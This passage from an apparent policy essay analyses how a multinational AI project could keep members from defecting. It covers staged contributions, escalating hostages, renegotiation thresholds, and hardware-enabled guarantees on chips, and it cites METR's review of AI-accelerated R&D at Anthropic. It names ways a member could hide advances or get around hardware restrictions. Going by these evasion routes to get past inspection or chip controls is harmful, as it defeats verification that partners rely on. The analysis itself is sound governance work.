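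The members would struggle to enforce the rule. An advance is often a collection of small adjustments, and A can honestly disagree with its partners about when these add up to something it must disclose. A can also hide a finished model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, when METR published its assessment, Anthropic had not released three models it finished training between July and October 2026. Partners who judged a member's progress by its public products would miss models like these.

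Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). A member of a joint project would have the same reasons to withhold such details, even though its partners would be entitled to them. Inspectors could have access to each member's training records and chips, but they would need to arrive before the member had used its advance to prepare to leave.

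### Contributing in stages

Members can deliver their contributions in instalments to limit how much any of them has at stake when power shifts. The yearly chip shipments suggested earlier for the chip state would be too infrequent here. If exit value doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold between yearly deliveries, by 68 per cent between quarterly ones and by 19 per cent between monthly ones.

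The members should stage the benefits as well as the contributions. Suppose A receives its staying value of 90 in nine monthly payments of 10. After three months, only 60 remains to be paid, so A would leave during the fourth month, when its exit value was still below 80. If the project paid A nothing until the end, A would stay until nearly month six. But a member that has contributed for months without receiving anything is badly exposed to hold-up, so its partners might have to put the delayed payments in a custodian's account.

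Stages are easier to check than advances, because inspectors can count chips and meter power. They also require little disclosure, and if a partner fails to deliver its instalment, the others withhold their next ones. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* similarly recommends that states set progressively stronger milestones for cooperation.

Some contributions cannot be divided into equally valuable instalments, which weakens this approach. Half of a model's weights may be useless while the whole set is worth billions, so the last instalment produces the kind of jump that worries Powell. An instalment also gives its owner no leverage if AI has made it unnecessary. C might hold back its last group of researchers and find that A's systems were already doing their work.

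### Hostages that grow with capability

The members could require A to keep its hostage at half of A's exit value, X, instead of fixing it at 20. A would post 20 at the start, 40 once X reached 80, and 90 at 180. Leaving would bring A half of X, so it would stay until X passed 180. This raises the limit from 2.75 times the original exit value to 4.5 times. In practice, A would add to its hostage at intervals and could leave between top-ups, so the limit depends on how often A tops it up.

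| How often A tops up | A leaves when X passes | Months, if X doubles every four |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 110 | 5.8 |
| Every four months | 130 | 6.8 |
| Every month | 157 | 7.9 |
| Continuously | 180 | 8.7 |

Even perfect indexing therefore adds only about three months at this pace. At a slower pace, such as a doubling every four years, continuous top-ups would keep A in the project for nearly nine years instead of about six.

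Patell and Guest suggest, quite speculatively, that the United States could increase the amount it holds in escrow as its economy grows, or post things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. They consider chips more promising. A state could house many of its AI chips in a country where it has little control and keep using them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The chips can stay there indefinitely, whereas a member that expects its deposit back on a fixed date can wait until then to break its promise. The value of the chips also largely keeps pace with AI progress, since each one can do more valuable work as AI improves, though newer chips will gradually make them obsolete.

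Somebody would have to estimate A's exit value, and A would want the estimate to be low. If A concealed part of its gain so that the custodian believed A's exit value was 80, A would post only 40 and could profitably leave once its true exit value passed 130. Even an honest estimate might be out of date by the time it arrived, because at the assumed rate A's exit value would rise by about 55 per cent during an inspection as long as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic.

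The alternative is to ask for the final amount at the start. A hostage of 90 would keep A from leaving until its exit value reached 180, with no need for measurement. But A would be pledging as much as it expects to gain from the project, and an honest member facing a real chance of wrongful forfeiture might refuse to join. Patell and Guest see a similar difficulty in setting an amount large enough to deter but small enough for a government to accept.

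Member A may also refuse to top up its hostage. The rule can treat refusal as a breach that forfeits A's existing hostage, but this threat works only while staying is better for A than leaving without the hostage. The custodian must therefore collect each increase before A's exit value outgrows the hostage already posted. A sufficiently powerful member might instead take its hostage back by force. Patell and Guest reply that the holder could destroy the hostage as soon as an attack began, so the attacker would have to strike the holder and its main target at the same time.

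### Renegotiating at set thresholds

The members could also agree in advance to change the shares when one member's capability passes certain levels. For example, A's share could rise to 100 once its exit value reaches 80, and to 110 once its exit value reaches 110. With its hostage of 20, A would then stay until its exit value passed 130. B and C would get 80 each instead of 90, but they would know the worst case when they joined, and A could not use each advance to justify a new demand.

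In principle, the shares could move much further. B would stay for as little as 10 and C for as little as 15, because both would lose their hostages by leaving. A could therefore demand up to 245 of the project's 270, and would stay until its exit value passed 265, as long as no pair left. B and C would be unlikely to join if they expected this. A ceiling on A's share would protect them, but the project would break up sooner if A's exit value rose above that ceiling.

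Thresholds create disputes over measurement, even when evaluators have good access and no wish to deceive. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Brinsa reports that the private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just below a twofold acceleration, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

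If a treaty gave A an extra 20 once acceleration reached a factor of two, a dispute over whether the factor was 1.97 or 2 would be worth 20. If A's share instead rose by 2 for each 0.1 increase in the factor, the same dispute would be worth only 0.6. Microsoft and OpenAI went further and dropped their AGI trigger.

A member can also refuse to renegotiate. Delay helps the member whose exit value is rising, so the agreement should say what happens if talks fail. Patell and Guest point to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party complained of a serious violation, a clock started, and United Nations sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. A joint project could similarly lock the current weights if members did not agree on new shares within thirty days. That would put pressure on A, but it would also let any partner start the clock just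 to get better terms. To discourage this, the agreement could require two members to start the clock, or charge a fee to any member whose complaint is rejected by inspectors.

### Scarce chips and power

The strongest argument that a project could survive a sharp gain is that even a better method needs chips, a site to house them, and power for the site. If A's AI replaced everything C contributes, A would still have nowhere to install its chips. If the lack of a site kept A's exit value at 100 or less, then A, with a staying value of 90 and a hostage of 20, would stay however good its software became. A might build its own site in as little as four months, so this restraint might not last long, but B would see the construction begin.

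The effect depends on which member makes the gain. If C made it, C would have excellent methods but no chips or site, and would probably need its partners even more than before, since a stronger model makes each chip more productive. A member that owned both chips and sites would not depend on its partners for them, which is a reason to have different members own those two inputs even if the project can split little else.

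METR found no significant bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next twelve months, though its view had changed several times and it was not confident. This is weaker evidence against the argument than it first seems, because Anthropic can buy compute from several suppliers, whereas a departing member would be trying to grow after its partners had cut it off. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, observes that AI companies run their models on vastly more compute than the public does and can therefore achieve much more with the same systems. A member that left with the weights and few chips would be limited in the same way as the public.

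*Some Simple Economics of AGI* suggests an objection, which is that better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed. This is true for any fixed level of capability, and it matters a great deal if the danger is one particular weapon or cyberattack. But if a member leaves in order to stay ahead, its rivals can use better algorithms too, and whichever has more chips will still tend to do better.

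The chips themselves could also enforce the agreement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips whose owners could change the agreed rules only through updates signed by certain states or by a large majority of the participants. Even the most powerful state could not easily abandon such an agreement alone. The technology may still be several years away. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also warns that if one side secretly found a way around the restrictions, the other might need time to unlock its own chips, and the cheating side would build up a lead in the meantime. If an agreement only monitored chips, either side could quit suddenly, but the other could respond at once.

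States that manufacture chips could still escape by making ordinary ones again, but only gradually. Under Powell's condition, members can survive a slow departure because they can adjust the terms before the shift in power in any one period exceeds what they save by staying together.
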